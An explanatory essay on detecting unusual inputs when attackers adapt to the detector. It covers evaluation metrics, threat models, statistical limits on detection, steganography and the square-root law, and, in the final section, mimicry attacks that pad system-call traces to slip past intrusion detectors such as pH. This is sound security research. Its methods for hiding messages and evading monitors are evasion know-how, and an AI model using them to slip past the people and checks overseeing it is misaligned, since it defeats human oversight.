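# Adaptive attackers who keep inputs looking like training data

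## How detectors of unusual inputs work, and what an adaptive attacker knows

A detector of unusual inputs compares each new input with a record of ordinary ones and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Banks use such detectors on card payments, companies use them on network traffic, and engineers add them to self-driving cars so that the software can hand control back to the driver in an unfamiliar scene. The designer seldom knows what the bad inputs will look like, but usually has a large sample of normal activity. Statisticians treat that sample as drawn from a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and the designer assumes that bad inputs will look different from inputs drawn from it.

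The assumption is often reasonable for accidents and equipment faults. It is much weaker against what researchers call an adaptive attacker, someone who knows that a detector is in place and shapes each input to pass it.

### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every detector gives each input a single score, higher for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose ten ordinary inputs score 5, 8, 11, 14, 20, 24, 31, 38, 52 and 67, and five bad ones score 35, 48, 60, 75 and 90. With these invented scores, four different thresholds give the following results.

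| Alarm when the score is above | Detection rate (bad inputs that raise an alarm) | False positive rate (ordinary inputs that raise an alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 45 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 55 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 70 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

No threshold catches all the bad inputs without false alarms, because one ordinary input, at 67, scores higher than three of the bad ones. Changing the threshold only chooses among the trade-offs in the table, and improving on them requires a score that better separates bad inputs from ordinary ones. An attacker can rework a bad input to lower its score, and one that scores 33 passes at every threshold in the table.

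Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a random input of the class to be caught scores higher than a random input of the other class, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The invented scores form 50 pairs of one bad and one ordinary input, and the bad one scores higher in 44 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank bad inputs as more normal than ordinary ones.

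Accuracy is a poor guide when bad inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is bad, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical to use. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), one of the standard measures in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). In the invented example, catching at least 95% of five bad inputs means catching all five, which raises the false positive rate to 30%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner suggest fixing the false positive rate at 1% and reporting the detection rate. In a system that receives a million ordinary inputs a day, even a 1% false positive rate means ten thousand false alarms a day.

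Published figures need careful reading because authors differ over which class to call positive. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), a paper on uncertainty in neural networks, treats ordinary inputs as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that gets through. AUROC is the same under either convention, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but FPR95 is not. When ordinary inputs are the positive class, the invented detector must let at least 95% of them through. That means all ten, and three of the five bad inputs pass with them. Its FPR95 is therefore 60%, compared with 30% under the other convention.

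### Three kinds of detector

An intrusion detection system watches a computer or a network for signs of a break-in. Some systems look for the signatures of known attacks, and a small variation in the attack usually gets past them. Others learn what normal activity looks like. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, take a design by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues as typical. It first records the requests that a program makes to the operating system while nobody is attacking it, and stores every run of six consecutive requests. It then scores new activity by counting the runs of six that are missing from the store. A mail program that suddenly edits the password file and starts accepting network connections would produce several such runs.

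Detectors of adversarial examples protect a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, such as a road sign that looks normal to a driver but that the car's software reads as a different sign. Researchers usually cap the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. For images, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

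Attackers usually find such a change by gradient descent. They calculate, for every pixel at once, which direction of change would bring the model's output closer to the one they want. Then they move the pixels a small step that way and repeat both steps, keeping the total change small.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors look for inputs that come from a source other than the training distribution, whether or not an attacker is involved. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car trained on city streets and then driven on rough open ground. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel. They score an input by the probability a classifier gives to its most likely answer, and treat a low score as suspicious.

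One of their results shows that a confidence score can help detect unusual inputs even when it is far too high to take literally. A classifier of handwritten digits, given pure random noise, named a digit with 91% confidence on average. Real digits mostly received even higher confidence, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

The attacker's task differs among the three kinds of detector. Against an intrusion detection system, the attack must still do its harm while leaving a trace that looks normal. Against a detector of adversarial examples, the attacker must fool the classifier and the detector at once. Against an OOD detector, the attacker targets the detector itself, and may alter an input that does not belong until the detector scores it as familiar.

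Much of the evidence on the two image problems comes from the small datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks. A defence can look stronger on MNIST than it is. Carlini and Wagner found that the method that worked best on MNIST was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10, and they advise against judging security on MNIST alone.

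### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues, test each detector against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists and tries to fool only the classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can search directly for an input that both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

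An attacker with limited knowledge of the real system can still train a substitute model on similar data and develop the attack against it. The attack often works on the real system too, because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task, a property researchers call transferability.

The limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers are both adaptive, so the word "adaptive" doesn't specify how much an attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks into white-box (full knowledge), black-box (little or none) and gray-box (anything between), and places adaptive attacks under white-box. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its parameters, and can test the defence for up to ten rounds. *TriShieldRAG* (2026),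 a study of defences for systems that look up documents before answering, describes its attacker as "adaptive but minimal". A claim that a detector withstands adaptive attack therefore means little unless the reader knows what information and access the attacker had.

### Why evaluators assume an informed attacker

Security evaluators normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The assumption comes from Kerckhoffs's principle (1883) in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random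 vector added to every output does not, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

A detector's picture of normal behaviour is a poor secret because it is easy to approximate and hard to replace. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) points out that an attacker who can observe the same application collects roughly the same harmless data that the detector learned from. Wagner and Soto note that two machines with the same operating system and settings produce much the same record of normal program activity, and that a partial copy is enough for the attacker. The defender cannot easily replace the secret without changing what the organisation or its software normally does. The detector's code is also hard to keep secret. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes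 that many detectors' designs are public, and that attackers can infer or steal the rest.

For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues regard a defence's success against a zero-knowledge attacker as a bare minimum, which does not show that it will withstand later attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it, and now regret not saying so more clearly.

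A serious objection is that real attackers often know much less and use much cruder methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) cite abundant evidence that actual attackers subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and say that security practitioners have therefore given defences against sophisticated attacks a low priority. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise start from a gap between the threats that academics study and the way organisations use AI. Even the altered road sign is a doubtful case, since Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that few people stand to make money from harming self-driving cars. Limited knowledge also hinders attackers. *SoK* (2024), which classifies attacks by what the attacker knows, found that information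 about the target model has a disproportionate effect on success.

The objection is a good reason to be careful about predicting what will happen to a particular system next year. Because of the same worry, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sensibly argues that anyone who studies an attack on security grounds should be able to name at least one realistic case. But the objection is a much weaker reason to trust a detector that has faced only uninformed attackers. Someone who cannot compute gradients can still make random changes and keep the ones that help, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) observes. Attackers also respond to what defenders install. Wagner and Soto expected that once a detector was widely used, the people who write attack scripts would build in the evasion, and anyone could then use it by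 running the scripts, without knowing how it worked.

Worst-case testing is also useful without assuming a particular attacker, because random tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a deliberate search may find one quickly. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, make a similar argument about network intrusion detection. They call full access to the detector "highly unrealistic", since outsiders can neither see nor query such systems. They still give their attacker full access, because a defence that withstands it should do at least as well under realistic conditions.

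### Passing one detector is not the same as being indistinguishable

An informed attacker who succeeds has made an input score as normal on a particular detector. The input may still differ from the training data in ways that detector doesn't measure. For example, an intruder who guesses passwords slowly enough will never set off an alarm that counts failed logins per hour, even if every guess comes at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff. A second detector that looked at time and place would catch the intruder.

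Two sources of data are statistically indistinguishable when no test, however much computing it uses, can tell them apart much better than guessing. Their total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then close to zero. This is a stronger condition than passing one detector, since a detector with a better score might still catch an attacker who has only done that. If the attacker's inputs came from a source identical to the training distribution, any detector, whatever score it used, would flag them exactly as often as ordinary inputs, so its detection rate would equal its false positive rate at every threshold.

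An unusual input can pass a detector even when no attacker is involved. One natural way to score images is by likelihood, which means training a model of the training distribution and flagging whatever it finds improbable. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) recounts that researchers trained several families of such models on CIFAR-10, and all of them assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the objects they had trained on. The two kinds of image are plainly different, so the fault lay in the score. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This catches some of these cases, but its performance varies drastically from one model to another.

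Most published attacks achieve only the weaker result. They lower the score of the detector under attack, but nothing in that procedure makes the attacker's inputs as a whole match the training distribution. For a while there seemed to be evidence that adversarial images achieved the stronger result. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had proposed testing whole batches using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two samples are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* reported that the test could not separate adversarial from natural CIFAR-10 images even with 10,000 of them, and argued that statistical tests would not work "without significant modification".

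A few years later, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reproduced the failure in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* and traced it to three faults in how the earlier researchers had run the test. Their measure of similarity between images was too crude, they had not tuned it to find differences, and they had assumed that adversarial images are independent of one another, which may be false when an attacker makes several from one original. Gao and colleagues instead compared images by the features that a trained classifier extracts from them, corrected the other two faults, and found that adversarial and ordinary images do come from different distributions.

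Later work has reduced the number of images needed. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, found that an MMD test on classifier features caught 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own test also compares how widely the features spread and how much they shift under added noise. It caught essentially every batch of ten at a budget of 4/255 and remained effective against an adaptive attack of their own design. That is encouraging, but withstanding an outsider's attack would be stronger evidence. These tests compare whole batches, so even a clear difference does not identify which images are adversarial. They also respond to any change in the source of the images, so a harmless change, such as a new camera, may set one off.

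## The statistics of telling two sources of data apart

The tests on batches of adversarial images worked better with more images, for a reason that applies to every detector. Statisticians treat detection as a hypothesis test. Ordinary inputs come from the training distribution, P, and the attacker's inputs come from another distribution, Q. The detector takes one or more inputs and classifies them as coming from P or Q. Besides false positives, it can produce misses, where the attacker's inputs raise no alarm.

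The probability distribution Q describes how often the attacker would send each possible input, even though a person chooses each one. If the attacker always sends the same input, Q gives that input a probability of 1.

### A ceiling on every detector

Once its threshold is fixed, a detector divides all possible inputs into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. The false positive rate is the probability that P gives to the alarm group, and the detection rate is the probability that Q gives to it. The total variation distance is the largest difference between P and Q over any group of inputs, so the difference over the alarm group cannot exceed it. Therefore:

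detection rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

Suppose a company sorts logins by time of day. Staff log in during working hours 70% of the time, in the evening 25% and at night 5%. For an intruder the figures are 60%, 25% and 15%. An alarm on every night login catches 15% of the intruder's logins, with a false positive rate of 5%. If the alarm also covers evening logins, it catches 40%, with a false positive rate of 30%. The gap between the catch rate and the false positive rate is 10 percentage points in both cases. This equals the total variation distance between the two sources, so no rule that looks only at these three periods can achieve a wider gap.

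The ceiling applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of P and Q. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector ranks inputs by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an input is under Q than under P. A night login has a ratio of 3, an evening login 1 and a daytime login about 0.86. Real defenders seldom know Q, so they usually do worse.

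*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses an equivalent form of the result. The lowest possible sum of a detector's false positive rate and miss rate is one minus the total variation distance. The distance also limits the AUROC. At a distance of 0.1, no score can have an AUROC above 0.595.

### Why more observations help the defender

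Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for many observations at once, so researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. KL(P, Q) is the average, over inputs drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of P's probability for the input to Q's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the logins above, it is about 0.053 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

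KL divergence has two useful properties. For independent observations it simply adds up, so n observations have n times the divergence of one. It also limits the total variation distance, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of half the divergence. Together these give a limit for n pooled observations:

total variation distance ≤ √(n × KL(P, Q) / 2)

Suppose the attacker keeps the divergence at 0.0002 nats per observation and the defender accepts a false positive rate of 1%. For 100 observations, the total variation distance is at most √0.01, or 0.1, so the detection rate is at most 11%. For 10,000 observations, the upper bound on the distance reaches 1 and no longer limits the detection rate.

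A ceiling on the detection rate may be higher than any detector can reach, so it helps to compare it with a case where the best possible rate is easy to calculate. Here, each observation comes from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, and the attacker raises the average by 0.02 standard deviations, which produces a divergence of exactly 0.0002 nats. The best detector averages the observations and raises an alarm when the average is too high.

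| Observations pooled | Ceiling on the detection rate | Best possible rate in the Gaussian case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | no limit | 37% |
| 40,000 | no limit | 95% |

A deviation that is almost undetectable in one observation is easy to detect across 40,000. In the long run the miss rate falls exponentially, in this case by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional 5,000 observations. Pooling observations therefore helps the defender, who will eventually detect an attacker who keeps repeating the same small deviation.

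This advantage is limited when an attacker needs only one input to succeed, because the attacker may finish before the evidence builds up. The defender also has to know which observations belong together. If only one observation in ten comes from the attacker, the average in the Gaussian case shifts by a tenth as much, the divergence falls to about a hundredth of its value, and the defender needs about a hundred times as many observations. Pooling also magnifies the effect of any error in the defender's record of P. If ordinary behaviour drifts upward by 0.02 standard deviations for some harmless reason, the test on 40,000 observations will raise a false alarm 95% of the time.

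### Hidden messages and Cachin's definition

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. In the standard illustration, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Alice has much the same problem as an adaptive attacker, since both must do something forbidden while producing data that look like P.

Cachin (2000) formalized this problem in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*. P is the distribution of innocent messages, and Q is the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. Cachin calls a scheme ε-secure if KL(P, Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget for images.) The definition is still in use, for example in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024).

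The definition implies a limit on how reliably the warden can detect hidden messages. If the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, and ε is measured in bits, the warden misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). When ε is 0.1 bits, that probability is at least 93%. But if Alice hides something in every letter, the divergence adds up. Her guaranteed chance of escaping detection falls to 50% over ten independent letters, and to about 0.1% over a hundred.

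Perfect security is possible in principle. If innocent messages were strings of random bits, Alice could encrypt her message with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, and the result would also be random bits. But as Cachin points out, no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. A proof of security applies only to the extent that its model of ordinary messages is accurate, and an attacker who relies on a poor model of P may be easy to catch.

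### The square-root law

If evidence accumulates, a hider who wants to stay hidden for longer has to deviate less each time. The square-root law, which Bash and colleagues proved for radio, describes how much less. Alice transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to tell her signal from background noise. Over n uses of the channel, Alice can send a number of bits proportional to √n while Willie's detector does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie's chance of error approaches zero as n increases or Bob can no longer read the message reliably.

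The proof uses the pooled bound from above. Let s be the power of Alice's signal as a fraction of the noise power.

1. When s is small, the divergence per observation is about s²/4. Halving the power therefore cuts the evidence to a quarter.
2. Over n observations, the total variation distance is at most about s × √(n/8).
3. To keep the distance below 0.1, Alice must keep s below about 0.28/√n. That is 0.28% of the noise power for 10,000 observations and 0.028% for a million.
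4. The number of bits Bob can recover is roughly proportional to the total signal power, n × s, which grows as √n.

A transmission that is a hundred times longer can therefore carry only ten times as many hidden bits. Willie can enforce this limit without knowing anything about Alice's code, by measuring the average power he receives. Random fluctuations in that average shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so he will eventually detect a signal whose power shrinks more slowly than that.

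A similar law applies to messages hidden in digital files. Bash and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a hider can safely change only about √n of a file's n symbols, such as the pixels of an image.

These theorems depend on their assumptions. The radio version assumes that both Bob's and Willie's channels are noisy, and that Alice and Bob share a secret that Willie lacks. Willie knows everything else, including the noise distribution and how Alice builds her code. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) notes that Alice and Bob don't need the secret if Bob's channel is better than Willie's. It also notes that the law fails in some settings. For example, when Alice hides information in the timing of items passing through a queue, the amount she can send may grow in proportion to n.

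The most important assumption is that the hider knows P. In the radio version, Alice knows that Willie's noise is Gaussian and knows a lower bound on its power. If she doesn't know a lower bound, Bash and colleagues can guarantee only that she can hide an amount of information that grows more slowly than √n.

With files, the result depends on how well each side knows P. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, explains that a hider who knows P perfectly can hide perfectly, and the square-root limit disappears. The limit applies when the hider knows P imperfectly and the detector knows it perfectly. Ker found a parallel law for the more realistic case in which both know P imperfectly.

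*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows how the radio limit can disappear as well. It proves the law for channels with a finite set of symbols, provided no mixture of Alice's non-silent symbols looks exactly like silence to Willie. If some mixture did, Alice could send those symbols in the right proportions and Willie would have nothing to detect.

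Knowing P well enough is hard for anything as complicated as text or photographs. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, proved that if a hider has only samples of ordinary messages, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of information hidden in each message. Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, in *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, observe that real schemes are often broken because their designers made false assumptions about how well the scheme could sample ordinary messages.

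The law therefore works against an attacker who must keep deviating while facing a defender with a good model of P. It helps defenders less if their detector relies on a rough approximation of P, because the attacker then only has to match the approximation. The law also assumes that the hider can make the deviation as small as necessary. Alice can do this by turning down her transmitter, but an intruder who needs a particular file has to copy all of it.

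### The most probable input is not a typical one

Detectors that score inputs by likelihood flag any input to which their model of P gives a low density, meaning a low probability per unit of volume. They don't compare P with Q. This method can fail in high dimensions, where the inputs with the highest density can be ones that almost never occur.

For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Real sequences almost always contain about 600 heads, because there is only one way to get all heads and an enormous number of ways to get about 600. Each of those sequences is less probable than all heads, but together they account for nearly all the probability.

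The same thing happens with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels. Suppose we draw 3,072 independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. But the squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, so a typical sample is about 55 units away, and nearly all are between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about 10^667 times higher than at a typical sample, but the region around the centre is so small that a sample almost never lands there.

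A detector that flags only low densities would rate the centre as the most normal input. The typicality test avoids this mistake by also flagging unusually high densities, but it can still miss plainly abnormal inputs. In this Gaussian example, the density depends only on distance from the centre, so an input with one number at 55.4 and the other 3,071 at 0 would pass.

### Image models that rate foreign images as more likely

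Some image models have given images of house numbers a higher likelihood than new images of the kind they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that calculates an exact density for each image, on CIFAR-10. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image. Glow averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. Images of a single flat colour were even more likely, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

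Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. House-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, nearer to its centre. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation from the averages and variances correctly predicted which set would get higher likelihoods. When they made images greyer, which reduces the variation, the likelihoods rose as expected.

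A density score can look excellent or useless depending on which unfamiliar data it is tested against. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports results for a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Plain likelihood separated the clothing from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC against handwritten digits was 0.165, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

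Researchers disagree about why models trained on CIFAR-10 give high likelihoods to images of house numbers. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute this to errors in the models. They assume that no image could come from both the CIFAR-10 source and the house-number source. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give house numbers a density of zero, so the high likelihoods must be mistakes.

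In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) doubt that assumption because even a trace of Gaussian noise makes every image possible under both distributions. They also argue that a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on how the designer represents the data.

For example, suppose cars are spread evenly between 5 and 20 kilometres per litre. Every car then has the same density, and none looks unusual. If we measure the same cars in litres per 100 kilometres, the scale again runs from 5 to 20, but the efficient cars are bunched together at the low end and the inefficient ones are spread out at the high end. Changing the units has given the least efficient car a sixteenth of the density of the most efficient one.

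Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any data, a change of representation that loses no information can give every input the same density or rank the inputs in any order. It can also swap the densities of a normal input and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In one demonstration, they generate an image with a few white pixels scattered over black. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a detector with the exact density rates white and black the same and flags one particular shade of dark grey.

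They concede that people rarely design a representation to defeat a detector. But cameras, compression and image resizing all change the representation, and designers seldom choose them with anomaly detection in mind. A change of representation that loses no information changes the density score but not the total variation distance, because every group of inputs keeps the same probability under both P and Q.

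More importantly for security, the two papers do agree that no test can be sure of beating chance unless the designer assumes something about the abnormal inputs. This is because, for any detector, removing the inputs that raise an alarm from a stream of ordinary inputs leaves a different source of data that the detector never flags.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest making the assumption explicit by scoring inputs with the ratio of P to a second distribution that represents the designer's guess about anomalies. This is close to the ideal likelihood-ratio test, and changing how the data is represented doesn't affect it. A reasonable guess may be good enough against accidents, but it is much less safe against an adaptive attacker, who can choose Q to make the guess wrong.

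### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with a high detection rate and a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when bad events are rare. Suppose one event in 100,000 is bad, the detection rate is 99% and the false positive rate is 0.1%. Ten million events then include 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary events, so only about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

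Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the detector while ignoring the base rate, the share of events that are bad. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are genuine = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

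Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are genuine if the detector catches every intrusive record, and 58% are genuine if it catches 70% of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine even if the detector catches everything. The false positive rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate.

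Axelsson acknowledges assuming the base rate at this imaginary site, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. The anomaly detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the site could tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills also suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

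Pooling evidence can help here too. Suppose a second detector with the same rates checked every alarm in the first example, and its errors were independent of the first detector's. About 98 genuine alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so about 91% would be genuine. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because an employee who does something odd but harmless may set off both detectors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, since acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

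An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse. If the attacker holds the total variation distance to 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% can catch at most 10.1% of the bad events. Ten million events would then produce about 10 genuine alarms and the same 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would be a real attack.

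## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detection systems

To evade a real detector, an attacker only has to match the features it measures, not the whole training distribution. Research on intrusion detection shows that this can be much easier. In a mimicry attack, the intruder arranges the attack so that its visible trace matches the detector's record of normal behaviour. Much of the early research on mimicry concerned a detector that Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico designed in the 1990s.

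### Forrest's record of normal behaviour

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Each of these requests is a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues reasoned that programs do damage by making system calls, so a detector that watched the calls might notice new attacks.

A complicated program rarely repeats a complete run exactly, but it does repeat short sequences of calls, because the calls sit at fixed places in the code. The detector therefore compares only short sequences, called windows, with its record. Forrest and colleagues tried windows of 5, 6 and 11 calls. To keep the method simple and fast, they ignored the calls' timing and arguments (details such as the name of the file to open).

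Their main test used sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 messages that varied in features such as length, content and forwarding, and sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls while handling them. The record held only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. They estimated that it covered about 0.00005% of all possible patterns of six calls, so a random series of calls would almost certainly raise an alarm.

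They then traced several attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program. With windows of six, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the comparisons failed, whereas normal mail produced essentially no failures. The researchers had added any mismatch from normal mail to the record, which partly guaranteed the result for normal mail, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms a busy mail server would produce. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later built records from live use as well as from designed tests in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

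Forrest and colleagues also listed attacks they expected their detector to miss, including an intruder logging in with somebody else's account and an intruder seizing a file in the moment before a program restricts access to it. In both cases the programs would make their usual system calls, even if the intruder did not know about the detector.

### When an attack can hide

Wagner and Soto studied an intruder who knows about the detector and has already taken control of a program. Taking control often leaves no sign in the system calls, because it changes which instructions run next without making any request to the operating system. The intruder risks detection later, when using the program to do harm. To avoid it, the intruder needs a harmful series of calls in which every window is already in the detector's record.

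Wagner and Soto described the problem with two sets. A is the set of all traces that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M is the set of all traces that achieve the intruder's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

For example, let letters stand for system calls, and suppose the detector uses windows of two calls. The program normally produces the trace p q r s q t, so the record contains the pairs pq, qr, rs, sq and qt. The intruder needs to make call p and later call t. Call q has no effect on the attack, so it can serve as padding.

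| Trace | Windows of two missing from the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p t | pt | alarm |
| p q t | none | no alarm |

The detector accepts p q t even though the program never produced it, because both of its pairs appeared separately in normal runs. Windows of three would catch this trace, since p q t is not in the record. But the intruder could then use p q r s q t, provided that r and s also don't disrupt the attack. This is identical to the normal trace, yet it can still do damage, because the detector ignores arguments and the intruder can make p open a different file. A longer window forces the intruder to use more padding but doesn't stop this attack.

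An intruder who needs t first and p afterwards cannot hide the attack by padding it, because the record contains nothing that follows t.

M, the set of system-call sequences that carry out the attack, is usually large. Wagner and Soto found that an intruder can add nearly any system call as padding without affecting the attack. The intruder can also reorder some steps or replace them with others that have the same effect.

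A computer can check for an overlap without trying traces one by one:

1. With windows of six, the detector's response to the next call depends only on the previous five. The program draws a map in which each position is a run of five calls and each arrow is a next call that the detector accepts.
2. It draws a second map that counts how many steps of the attack are complete. Padding leaves the count unchanged.
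3. It combines the two maps, so that each position holds both the last five calls and the number of completed steps.
4. It explores every position that the intruder can reach from the moment of taking control. If it reaches one where the attack is complete, the route there is a trace that evades the detector. If it runs out of positions first, no such trace exists.

Computer scientists call these maps finite automata, and the search time grows only polynomially with their size. Wagner and Soto's detector map typically had a few thousand positions and their attack map about half a dozen. Combining them gave tens of thousands of positions, which took less than a second to search.

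A defender can run the same search before installing a detector. Finding no overlap proves that the detector will catch every version of the attack in M, but it may still miss versions the defender didn't think to include.

### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tested the idea on pH, a detector built by Anil Somayaji and Forrest. They chose it mainly because it was the only such system whose source code they could obtain. pH used windows of six calls. It raised alarms and also slowed suspicious programs. The delay before each call doubled with every mismatched window among the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches made the delay 1,024 times longer.

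They trained pH for two days on a server program that handled hundreds of large file downloads. They then picked an existing attack on that program, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it.

The first search found no overlap. Three of the calls in the attack never appeared at any point the intruder could reach through the record, so padding could not help. But the intruder did not need them. Two only opened an interactive session, and Wagner and Soto rewrote the attack so that it made a lasting, harmful change to the system directly. For the rewritten attack, the search found a trace with no mismatches, which pH would have missed however few mismatches it tolerated. The process took a few hours once the software was ready.

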